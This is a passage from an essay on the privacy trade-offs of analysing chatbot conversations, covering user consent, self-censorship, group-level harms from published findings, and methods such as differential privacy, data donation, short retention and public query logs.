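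### What people expect, and whether they hold back

OpenAI argues in one privacy case that the plaintiff consented because its terms and privacy policy tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Two other users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled them because outside companies review millions of chats without consent, as Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports. The courts may decide whether the terms amount to legal consent, but their rulings won't show what users thought they were agreeing to.

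Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising text and drafting emails. The material they gave the students contained names, addresses and other sensitive details, but they didn't mention that they were studying privacy. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, an on-screen panel highlighted some of the sensitive details before each message was sent, with options to remove, disguise or generalise them. The students then took more care, sometimes going beyond the panel's suggestions.

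The result should make providers cautious about treating silence as approval, because the students were indifferent partly because of what they hadn't noticed. But the evidence is weak. The sample was tiny, most of the details weren't the students' own, and everyone used the panel second, so practice could explain some of the change. The study also didn't test whether people mind a model counting patterns in their chats. People who donated chats for research don't provide better evidence on that question, because handing over the text is a much bigger step than having patterns in it counted.

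A reminder changed what the students typed, which gives some support to the premise about self-censorship. Huxiu warns that people who fear being reported will hide the thoughts they need help with. This is plausible, but the students were responding to a warning panel rather than a police referral, and ten students are too few to show how large the effect is. Researchers could measure it with a randomised experiment. They would tell each group of users about one use of their chats (research counts, rule enforcement, police referrals or advertising), ask whether it was acceptable, and see whether the group's questions changed.

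Self-censorship would also distort the audits. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to 20% of immigration questions and 5% of others, and immigration makes up 30% of one group's questions. The group's overall rate of bad answers is 9.5%. If the group asks half as many immigration questions because its members fear the authorities, the rate falls to about 7.6%. The chatbot would seem to be treating the group better, even though its answers had not improved.

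### When the finding is about a group

A published pattern can hurt people whom nobody has identified. A study might find that 3% of chats in one minority language ask about working without a permit, compared with 1% in other languages. An employer who reads this might stop interviewing people who speak the language, even though 97% of the chats didn't ask about this, and asking about a rule isn't the same as breaking it. The employer's decision would also harm speakers who have never used a chatbot, and who couldn't have protected themselves by opting out.

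Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged this kind of group harm as a remaining risk. Differential privacy doesn't prevent it, because removing any one speaker's chats would barely change the 3% figure.

Anthropic doesn't count population-level findings as a privacy harm. Its example is that some Claude users are looking for work. That is true of millions of people, and nobody can show that a particular person is among them. The company makes an exception when a group is so narrow that belonging to it exposes its members, such as one recognisable local congregation. It writes that other concerns about groups belong in the design and approval of each study, and that blurring large patterns would seriously damage the research.

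Anthropic is right that a ban on group findings would be self-defeating, because reporting that a chatbot gives Nigerian women worse health advice means publishing a fact about Nigerian women. But the assurance that "no individual can be shown to be among them" only addresses exposure, and the rejected job applicants' complaint is about how others treat them. Leaving that complaint to study approval leaves the decision to Anthropic, whose account of the pilot gives affected communities no part in it.

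A researcher looking for skews can avoid much of the problem by reporting what the chatbot did rather than what its users asked about. Readers would blame the provider for answers that were wrong twice as often in one language, but they might become suspicious of that language's speakers if the report said they ask about permits. The researcher may need the mix of topics to make a fair comparison, but can often use it in the calculation without publishing it.

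Communities also have reason to ask for firm rules. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of support for geographical analysis as one of its protections against misuse. In 2026 the Stanford group used the same system, since renamed, to compare 19 countries. That comparison was useful and carried little risk, but it shows that a provider can drop such a protection to make a study possible.

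### What each method leaves in the provider's hands

The methods differ in how much private text they require and where it ends up.

| Method | What the provider must hold | Who else may hold private text |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering and classification | A sample of chats until the model has labelled them | Nobody, if only patterns and counts leave |
| Counterfactual replay | Users' real messages | Nobody |
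| Differential privacy | The same chats as without noise | Nobody |
| Differential privacy in sealed hardware | Encrypted text that it can't read | Nobody |
| Data donation | Nothing beyond the histories users already keep | Researchers, and sometimes a second AI company |
| Synthetic users | Nothing from real people | Nobody |

Data donation needs nothing new from the provider but creates another copy, which someone could steal or a court could demand.

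Short retention is the best protection against later demands, because nobody can hand over text that no longer exists. OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days, except when it has legal, safety or security reasons to keep them. A court can create such a reason by ordering the company to preserve its logs. Thirty days is far longer than a large provider needs to collect enough conversations to find the gap between 6% and 4%. Drift is harder to study, because it requires comparing current answers with last year's. A provider could ask the same questions about its conversations every month, keep the counts and delete the text, but it could never ask new questions about the deleted conversations.

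Opt-outs give each person a choice, but only if people can find them. Nezhad and colleagues cite research showing that users struggle to find ChatGPT's setting for keeping their chats out of model training. Opt-outs can also hide a skew if the people the chatbot serves worst are the most likely to opt out. People should still have that choice, but auditors should ask for the number of people in each group who opted out.

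Software on the user's own device can remove names from a message before sending it, as the panel in the students' experiment did. The panel was designed to ignore health and financial details, and a chatbot can't give advice about an illness unless the user mentions it. Most of the sensitive information in a chat will therefore still reach the provider, unless the chatbot itself runs on the device or in sealed hardware.

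Separating research from enforcement would do more to answer the objection. Anthropic already separates the outputs, and could go further by barring its Safeguards team from using research results to start an investigation unless someone's life is in danger. Some spammers and fraudsters would stay active longer, though safety runs would still catch many of them. The promise would be easy for users to understand, and an outside inspector with access to the records could check that the company had kept it.

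Those records could be a public query log. Anthropic publishes the questions and results of its outside studies, but not a list of its safety runs. A log could list every question the company used its users' chats to answer, how many conversations the model read, and whether the results went to an enforcement team. Entries about live investigations could be published after a delay. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The most useful figures would be how many accounts its systems flagged, how many of those its staff read, how many they reported, and how many of the reports involved no real threat.
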